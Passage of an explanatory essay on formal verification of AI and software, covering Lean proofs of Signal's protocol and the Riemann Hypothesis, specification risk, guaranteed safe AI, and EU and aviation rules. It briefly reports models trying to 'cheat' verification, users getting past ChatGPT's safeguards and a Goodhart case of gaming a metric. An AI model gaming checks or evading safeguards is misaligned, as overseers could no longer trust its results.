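The formal statement is the hardest part to check. Lecture notes from MIT use the term "specification risk" for the possibility that a formal statement differs from what its author meant. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a Lean proof that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. Another user looked at the code and found a placeholder where the zeta function should have been. The kernel can't detect such a substitution. If the placeholder were a function with no zeros, "every zero lies on this line" would be trivial to prove.

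Somebody has to check that each formal statement means what was intended, which takes a lot of reading in a large project. The Lean companion to *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026) contains machine-checked proofs of 3,653 theorems, but only an AI model reviewed whether the theorems match the book's claims.

### AlphaProof Code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that the AI agents in its AlphaProof Code system had proved security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same encryption protocol as Signal.

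The proofs cover two parts of the protocol, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. PQXDH lets two people establish a shared secret, even if one is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the encryption keys, so someone who steals one key can read only a limited part of the conversation. The specifications for both state who can read a message, how each person knows who the other is, and what stays protected after a key is stolen.

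According to DeepMind's account, quoted in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running on the model Gemini Carbon then wrote the proofs. Finally, agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of the code for people to recheck.

The proofs are about the binary, the file of machine instructions that the processor runs. It was compiled for Linux on a common type of Arm processor. A proof about the source code would not rule out mistakes made by the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agents first had to define in Lean what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. An addition instruction, for example, puts the sum of two registers into a third and drops any digits that don't fit. The proofs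 then show that thousands of these changes together produce the behaviour in the specification.

| Part of the Lean code | Lines | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications and description of the machine | about 26,000 | people have to trust these |
| Proofs about the protocol | 1.2 million | by Lean |
| Proofs that the binary follows the protocol | 5.3 million | by Lean |

The line counts for the proofs come from Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, and the figure of 26,000 comes from Libnanews. By these counts, people had to trust about one line for every 250 lines of proof. An error in those trusted lines could still undermine the proofs. For example, if an instruction were defined incorrectly, the proofs would be valid but would not apply to the real processor.

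DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications are strict enough to exclude real mistakes, though DeepMind tried only two. The project found no new vulnerabilities.

The work took four weeks, whereas DeepMind says such a task has historically taken expert teams years. But the researchers could build on earlier proofs about smaller parts of the code, and Google would not disclose the cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). The proofs leave out group chats, according to Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?*, and they assume that some basic cryptographic functions are secure. They also don't cover the rest of the app, and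 Tom's Hardware notes that code added to copy messages elsewhere would probably go undetected.

The researchers put most of their effort into specifications rather than proofs. Tom's Hardware quotes them as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told Wired that the team did not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs unsupervised, because it would then be setting the standard for its own work.

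#### Other verified software

Other projects suggest that proofs about code in general are taking less work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that proved curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses, correct without changing the code that runs. The system finished in hours, but people first had to supply the contracts, which state what each function requires and guarantees.

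*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates an average cost of a few dollars per line of code, varying widely across algorithms and models. It also reports that models still try to "cheat", which is one reason to keep the statements out of their control.

Agents can also translate existing proofs. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers spent years proving that the programs it produces behave as their source code specifies. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents rewrote it in Lean in six weeks. The agents had the original proofs to work from, so this doesn't show that they could have verified a new compiler as quickly.

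### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics has an advantage over software here, because many important statements are short and experts have already agreed on them. In August 2026 a team at Anthropic set its Claude models to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and they finished in eleven days. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, occasional comments on priorities, and some encouragement.

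Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself. He said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians had understood a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so the Lean version added certainty but no new ideas.

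On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, which determines how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

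The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they never accept a false proof. All the checkers worked from an exported file of raw proof steps, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

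People also wrote the Lean statement, before Claude found the proof. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how they added the statement to Mathlib. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

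OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, shows what can happen without such an agreed statement. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists, which is part of another famous problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the problem's official description specifically excludes. This is one critic's view, but running the kernel again can't settle the disagreement because it is about what the theorem means.

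#### Correct but not understood

The checks on Alpöge's proof are strong evidence that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* reports that Alpöge admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that since the proof had satisfied the computer, it would very likely satisfy him too, but that he did not understand it yet.

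A program can confirm every step of Alpöge's proof, even though no person could read all of it. MYCIN, by contrast, gave reasons that a physician could read, but no program could confirm that they were medically sound.

Much of the length was unnecessary. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote, as quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions made with Claude. One, meant to be more readable, has about 300,000 lines, and the other has about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*. There was little risk in shortening it, because the checkers could test each new version.

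The 76,000 lines of Lean do not explain the argument for the Riemann hypothesis to a reader. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has described the central argument in 15 steps, and others have written accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI models did much of the writing of the two long accounts and that nobody had independently reviewed either in full by the end of November. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

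### Translating ordinary language

A chatbot's answer to a customer has no agreed formal statement, so a program has to translate both the answer and the relevant policy into logic before it can check the answer. Such translations can be useful even without a chatbot. For example, Mehta mentions in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that researchers in France have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

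Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy document. A language model turns the document into variables and logical rules, which staff can inspect and correct. When a customer asks the chatbot a question, a language model translates the question and the answer into the same variables. A solver then determines whether the rules prove the answer, contradict it or leave it open.

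The solver's part is reliable, but the translation may not be. Suppose a bank's policy reads, "We waive the application fee only if the applicant has a savings account." Ana has a savings account, and the chatbot tells her she won't have to pay the fee. Let S stand for "has a savings account" and W for "the bank waives the fee".

| Translation of the policy | What the solver finds for Ana |
|---|---|
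| W → S (correct) | the answer is open, since an account holder may still have to pay |
| S → W (wrong) | the answer is proved |

The second proof is valid because W follows from S and S → W, and Lean's kernel would accept it too. But it proves a claim about a policy that the bank doesn't have, so Ana may be charged a fee despite a "verified" answer to the contrary.

One precaution is to translate each sentence several times and use the solver to check whether the versions are equivalent. Here it would find a customer who has an account but gets no waiver, which the first version allows and the second forbids. The comparison exposes the mistake only if at least one translation is right. Another precaution is to turn the rules back into English, much as MYCIN's templates did, so that a credit officer can read them.

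The model can also mistranslate the customer's own words. If Ben says that he missed two payments last year, the model has to classify whether those count as a recent default. If it doesn't count them as one, the solver may prove that he qualifies for a loan, even if the policy was translated perfectly.

#### How accurate are the translations?

Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99% for its checks, but this is the seller's best-case figure, and accuracy may be lower on a typical policy. Errors also accumulate over a long document. If a model translated each sentence correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 60% chance of translating a 50-sentence policy without error.

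Mathematical problems are usually worded more precisely than company policies, but they are still hard to translate into a formal language. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* presents AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems in Lean. For practice material, another model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Its reported success rate on a first attempt was 60%. Mistranslations matter less in training, where the system can still practise on the altered problem, than when a customer relies on the answer.

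#### Checking a model's reasoning

A solver can also check the steps that a language model writes on the way to an answer. Each step becomes a formula, and the solver tests whether it follows from the known facts and the earlier steps. Suppose a model is explaining the loan network's decision about Ben, who is in group 0 with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.5:

1. Ben's income exceeds his debt by 0.3.
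2. The network approves people in group 0 if that gap is above 0.2.
3. So anyone with Ben's income and debt gets a loan.

Given the network's formula, the solver can prove the first two steps. It rejects the third and returns a counterexample, an applicant in group 1 who has the same income and debt but scores 0.1. But if the translator omits "anyone" and writes the third step as a claim about Ben alone, the solver accepts it. The explanation then passes the check without revealing the network's bias against group 1.

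Even a correct translation shows only that the written argument is valid, and the model may have made up that argument after reaching its answer. A theorem is true however the model arrived at its proof. But when a language model refuses someone a loan, the difference matters to the applicant, because a valid argument for the refusal may not be the reason for it.

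## What does a proof leave open?

A test shows how a system handled the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every input in a stated set. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a failure. A car that fails once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of passing the same test, and it would take about three million miles without a failure to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Even then, the result would hold only while conditions stayed the same. If human drivers became more aggressive around such cars, the earlier miles would be poor evidence about later ones.

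Tests are least reliable when someone is deliberately looking for failures. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A proof rules out any violation of the proven property within the set of cases it covers, so an attacker can't find one there. Wing points out that companies such as Intel, Microsoft and Amazon already use formal verification on hardware and software that have too many cases to test them all.

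A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to prove. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) name five challenges in verifying AI systems: modelling the environment, specifying the property, modelling a system that learns, making solvers fast enough, and designing systems to be correct from the start. A faster verifier cannot supply a missing description of the environment or the property.

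### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems around these descriptions. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components. They rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Purpose | A weak version | A very strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
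| World model | predicts the effects of the AI's outputs | a trained simulator that nobody can read | a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | defines which effects are acceptable | rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | a complete statement of everything people might want |
| Verifier | shows how far the AI meets the specification | a standard set of tests | a guaranteed limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough to read |

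The world model lets the guarantee cover outcomes as well as outputs. A proof about the loan network can establish who gets a loan, but proving that no loan will ruin a borrower would require a model of borrowers' lives, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as that model.

### A verified car that crashed

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural networks that steer a small racing car, then drove the car in a real corridor. The car measures its distance from the walls with LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser rays and times their reflections. The network turns these distances into a steering angle ten times a second.

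The researchers wrote equations for the car's motion and for each ray. If a wall is 0.75 metres to the side and a ray meets it at 60 degrees from the perpendicular, the ray should measure 0.75/cos 60° = 1.5 metres. The researchers wanted to verify that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run that includes a right turn. The car could start anywhere in a 20-centimetre range across the corridor. For two of the networks, the verifier had to divide that range into slices 0.2 centimetres wide, and each slice took more than an hour on average to check.

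The proofs assumed that every ray returns the true distance. In the corridor, some surfaces deflected the rays, and the sensor then detected nothing. The 1.5-metre reading would become 5 metres, the sensor's maximum, and the network would steer as if the wall had a gap.

Ivanov and colleagues ran each network ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the corridor unchanged. The table combines their results for the twelve networks that used 21 rays. DDPG and TD3 are the training algorithms.

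| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, corridor unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trained with DDPG, proved safe | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 trained with DDPG, no proof | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 trained with TD3, proved safe | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 trained with TD3, no proof | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One of the verified networks crashed the car in all ten runs in the unchanged corridor. Its proof was correct, but it showed only that the car is safe if the readings are accurate.

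Once the surfaces were covered, networks with a proof were safe in 91% of runs and networks without one in 90%. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in these runs, but the counts support only the narrower conclusion that the equations described the covered corridor well. Having a proof did not identify the safer networks, and the training algorithm was a much better guide to which ones would cope with bad readings.

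A guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 - ε)^n. For a seven-second run of 70 steps, the guarantee is 93% with ε = 0.001 and 49% with ε = 0.01. But somebody has to know an ε that holds at every step. An average error rate over the whole corridor would be misleading if most of the bad readings came at one turn.

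The car could also check the assumption as it drives. Seshia and colleagues recommend that systems identify and monitor their assumptions about their surroundings. For example, a jump from 1.5 to 5 metres between neighbouring rays could trigger the brakes. This works only if there is a safe fallback, and *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* gives the example of an aircraft in bad weather, which cannot simply stop making decisions.

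The remaining option is to include the fault in the model. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the turn in simulation, the network that had crashed the car every time was safe in only 24% of runs. This reproduced the problem, but they could not train a network that withstood it. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car again and treats the reflections as adversarial noise.

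### The dispute over program verification

The philosopher James Fetzer described the underlying problem in his 1988 article "Program Verification: The Very Idea". Logic can settle what follows from an algorithm because an algorithm is an abstract structure, but a running program is a physical process, and Fetzer argued that only observation can establish how it behaves. He thought people who spoke of proving programs correct were confusing algorithms with running programs.

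Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a similar argument using the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal bugs. Their check did not cover a defective transistor or the Martian atmosphere. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

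Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

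Both points apply to the racing car. Its proof could not show that the readings were true, and it took observation to discover that they were false. But the sensor equations specified exactly what the readings should have been, so the fault was easy to identify. Fetzer's argument rules out certainty about physical systems, but a proof can still be useful as one part of the evidence, alongside tests of its assumptions.

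Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different objection in 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it, use it in other work, and find mistakes along the way. In their view, proofs about programs are so long and tedious that nobody would do this for them, so mathematicians would never have the same confidence in them.

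They were right that few people would read such proofs. But small independent checkers now find invalid steps in place of human readers, and mathematicians have accepted machine-checked proofs millions of lines long that nobody has read. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

The objection still applies to the specification, since a checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so people will have to examine both with particular care. She adds that a proof has value only if other people and institutions are willing to rely on it. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe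 that it concerns the system the company actually uses.

### Properties that nobody can define

There is no formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a network recognises pedestrians. Wing expects that people will be able to verify only what they can formalise, and suggests that some desirable properties, such as transparency, may never be formalised.

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down and does not mention recognition. The racing car's specification was of this kind, but proving it also required an equation for what the sensor measures at each position. Such an equation exists for straight walls but not for a pedestrian in a raincoat at dusk. Specifying the whole system therefore avoids having to define a pedestrian in the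 property, but the verifier still needs an environment model that covers how pedestrians look to a camera.

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider specifications in which a trained network supplies the meaning of a word such as "pedestrian". The proof then depends on the network's labels, as it does in neurosymbolic systems.

Another approach is to replace a vague idea with something measurable. A developer might define harm to patients as the number of emergency hospital visits. Ordinarily, more harm means more visits, but an AI system given the goal of reducing visits could meet it by discouraging sick people from seeking help. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may therefore have to be very accurate, especially for a system that is good at planning. They reply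 that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what the system should do, and so face the same problem.

### Models of people and biology

Dickson argues mainly against the hope of proving that AI will not cause harm through biology or persuasion. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need data about the initial state of what it simulates. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

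One commenter on the post replies that Dickson has chosen a much harder problem than the one Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, which was to build DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine can meet that specification by comparing each order with a list, without simulating a person. The guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, which is the case Dickson worries about most.

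Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replies in the discussion of Dickson's post that the laws of physics relevant to everyday life are already known, and that engineers can design systems to be provably safe. Another participant doubts that the laws help much, because engineers rely on approximations found by experiment that hold only in particular settings. For example, nobody has derived the freezing of water from fundamental physics without such approximations.

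The problem arises even when everything involved is software. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. But a third commenter points out that proving it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a description of every system the program might contact.

People are at least as hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for a whole set of possible behaviours rather than predicting one. Such a proof can be sound without an accurate theory of psychology, but Seshia and colleagues warn that very broad sets produce too many false alarms. If the set includes any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, a car can never be proved safe passing a busy pavement at normal speed. Someone therefore has to exclude some behaviours to get a useful result, and the guarantee holds only if people don't do those things.

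Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI's model could be as opaque as the rest of its network, and because an attacker needs only one plan to work while a safety proof has to cover every plan. Dickson's objection is strongest against guarantees about open-ended harm and much weaker against guarantees about narrow properties of machines designed to be checked.

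### Safe, readable, or both

Verification and transparency often support each other, but a system can have one without the other. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their guarantee could hold for an AI system that nobody can interpret. Conversely, the admissions program at St George's was readable but discriminatory.

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes transparency as an aid to checking, since inspectors who can see inside a system have more ways to find faults. It also asks whether 100,000 logical rules would still be easier to understand than a statistical model. DEC's trouble with XCON's 6,200 rules is a reason to doubt that they would.

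A proof about the loan network can satisfy one person and be useless to another. The network refuses everyone whose debt is at least as large as their income, because both neurons are then zero. A bank could prove this and present it as a guarantee against reckless lending. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the network treats the two groups differently.

An applicant in group 1 with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.5 scores 0.1, and the bank turns her down. She needs to know why she was refused and what would have changed the decision. A contrastive explanation can show that the bank would have accepted her if she had been in group 0. The bank can prove this without proving anything about other applicants, and proving something about one answer is often much easier than proving it about every answer a system could give.

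An explanation given to one applicant does not show how many others the bank treats the same way. An auditor needs results that cover all applicants, such as a proof of individual fairness or a counterexample to it, but does not need to interpret the network's neurons. The auditor must be able to read the specification, question its assumptions about who applies, and confirm that the verified network is the one the bank uses.

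To repair a fault, an engineer has to find it. A counterexample gives an input on which the system fails, and knowledge of the system's internal workings helps to locate the cause, which in the loan network is the weight of 0.2 on group membership. The engineer also needs a list of the assumptions behind each proof, because the finished system has to monitor them.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a program that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote ordinary Python code for the method the network had learned. His group then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. The same work can serve an engineer, who can read the code, and an auditor, who can rely on the proof, but Tegmark calls it a toy example.

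### The programmes in 2026

*Safeguarded AI*, the largest test of these ideas, has narrowed its aims. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, with £59 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against a world model and a specification.

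In November 2025 the programme cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the team into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple is now an adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme.

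Ammann's plan of May 2026 says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. One project Dalrymple suggested is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The plan still includes physical systems and decisions such as balancing an electricity grid, but the first applications are in software, where engineers can describe much of the environment exactly. DeepMind's proofs about Signal's encryption library also concern software.

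Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for making AI itself safe. A verified firewall can block a class of attacks, whether a person or an AI launches them, but it does not guarantee what an AI system will do anywhere else.

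## Do laws and safety standards ask for formal proof?

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and transparent, but it does not require formal proof of these properties. Aviation rules for ordinary software come closer, because they already let companies replace some tests with proofs. Aviation regulators are now drafting rules for learned components.

### The AI Act

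Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing whether people are creditworthy, so a bank in the EU that used the loan network would have a high-risk system. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, that article now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys.

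Under Article 13, the provider that developed a system must make its operation transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it properly. The main evidence is the instructions for use, which must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A company selling the loan network could prove how large a gap between income and debt each group needs for approval, and print this in the instructions. It could also print the error rates from its tests, and nothing in Article 13 gives the proof more weight than those rates.

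Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer examined a draft of the EU's AI Act and found no guidance on how to certify that an algorithm is transparent (*Bridging the Transparency Gap*, 2023). They also point out that the law treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as holding someone responsible for a mistake, whereas research on explainable AI tends to treat it as a property of the algorithm. Under the final Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, without an outside body.

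Article 15 is the closest match to what verifiers do. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which a backup system can help achieve. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against inputs an attacker has designed to make the model err, which are what a robustness verifier searches for.

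The article does not mention certified accuracy, though it would be a natural figure to declare. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide to compliance, lists documented error rates and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions.

A verifier would also need a more precise requirement than "appropriate". If both figures on a loan application can be wrong by the same amount, Ana's approval is safe for any error below 0.2, but Ben's only for errors below 0.05, because an income of 0.75 and a debt of 0.55 would give him a score of exactly 0.2. Whether the network is robust for Ben therefore depends on how large an error somebody chooses to allow for. The article leaves such details to benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission is to encourage.

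Technical standards could supply the number. A company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised for this purpose is presumed to comply with the law. But Bollig (2025) observes in *A Brief Account of Explainability, Interpretability, and Verifiability in AI* that even standards rarely contain formal definitions.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on most of the uses in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

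The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may already require explanations of fully automated decisions. Gyevnar and colleagues describe a long dispute over this. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled it in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be.

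This is close to a contrastive explanation. The applicant in group 1 with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.5 could learn that the bank would have approved her with a debt below 0.4. A solver can prove this, but the court asked for an explanation that people can understand, not a proof. The bank could also truthfully tell her that it would have approved her if she had been in group 0, and a solver cannot determine which of the two statements the law requires.

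### Proofs about ordinary flight software

Aviation authorities judge most flight software by a guideline called DO-178C. It sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. Its levels run from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft. Companies traditionally meet many of the objectives with reviews and tests.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, lets companies use formal analysis to meet some of the standard's objectives. Engineers call this getting "credit" for a proof. The company must write the property in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, use a sound method, and justify every assumption. If proofs replace tests, it must also show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no code without a purpose. It must still run some tests on the actual hardware,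 because a proof about the code may not cover the machine that runs it.

Formal tools can also help without replacing tests. The American avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace (2019) reports that a tool for generating tests from requirements was first used for certification in September 2018 and saved $1.5 million on one programme.

These rules fit learned models badly. For critical software, engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code's branches that the tests have exercised, to find code that no requirement explains. Darren Cofer of Collins argues in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that this measure fails for neural networks because full coverage is too easy to achieve. In the loan network, two applicants are enough to exercise every branch. Ana activates both neurons and gets a loan, while someone in group 0 with an income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.8 activates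 neither and is refused. These tests reach full coverage without including anyone from group 1.

Cofer makes a similar point about traceability. DO-178C calls for engineers to trace code back to the requirements it implements, much as MYCIN's builders could trace a conclusion to a rule, but a weight in a neural network does not correspond to any particular requirement.

### The Collins study

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins investigated whether formal methods could fill this gap. Their 2023 study, ForMuLA, used a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimates are for maintenance on the ground, not for controlling the aircraft.

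The study checked three kinds of property: stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Stability means that small changes in the inputs do not change the estimate much. Robustness concerns unusual inputs, near the edge of the conditions for which the network is intended. One example of intended behaviour is monotonicity, which means, for instance, that the estimated life should not increase if a sign of wear grows over a series of readings. The study also checked the quality of the data, but with statistical methods.

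Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe the proofs in more detail in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. Properties meant to hold for all inputs were too hard to check directly, so they replaced each one with a set of local properties at points in the test data. They then combined abstract interpretation with simulations that search for counterexamples.

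The substitution weakens the result. A bank that proved robustness around each of its last thousand applicants would have no guarantee about an applicant who falls between them. Kirov and colleagues leave measuring this gap to future work. EASA concludes that formal methods can help meet several of its objectives, but the tools need to handle larger networks.

Cofer also describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network using the verifier Marabou. The analysis confirmed that the network always turns away, as intended, when two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But it also found that the network does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance in the specification. Finding such a fault before anyone relies on the network may be as valuable as a proof.

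ForMuLA's proofs show which kinds of evidence a regulator might accept, but they are not an approval of the bearing estimator. Neither study was an application to approve a learned component for service.

### The rules for learned components

EASA's guidance is still provisional. Its concept papers set objectives for learned components and suggest "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods the agency expects to accept for meeting those objectives. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) describe the guidance as advocating formal methods for this purpose. A company may still choose other methods.

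EASA's latest concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent during parts of the operation. EASA (2026) still called it a proposal in a paper for a September conference.

Binding rules will come separately. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to aircraft, but aviation law has to take them into account. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out general guidance in line with those duties. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the guidance to particular areas of aviation.

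The industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, that has existed since 2019. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target of 31 December 2026.

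Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft shows where proofs could fit. Engineers first define the conditions in which the component will operate and collect data that represent them. After training, they have to show that the model has no unintended behaviour, including near and between the training points and at the edge of the intended conditions. They then show that the version installed on the aircraft keeps the properties of the trained model. A proof could support the second step. The third is needed partly because computers round numbers, so the installed model's results can differ from those of the exact formula.

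### ISO/IEC 24029-2

One international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), is specifically about formal methods for neural networks. It describes how to select, apply and manage these methods, including solvers and abstract interpretation, when assessing robustness. It also covers four kinds of property, each of which the loan network can illustrate.

| Property | Question | Answer for the loan network |
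|---|---|---|
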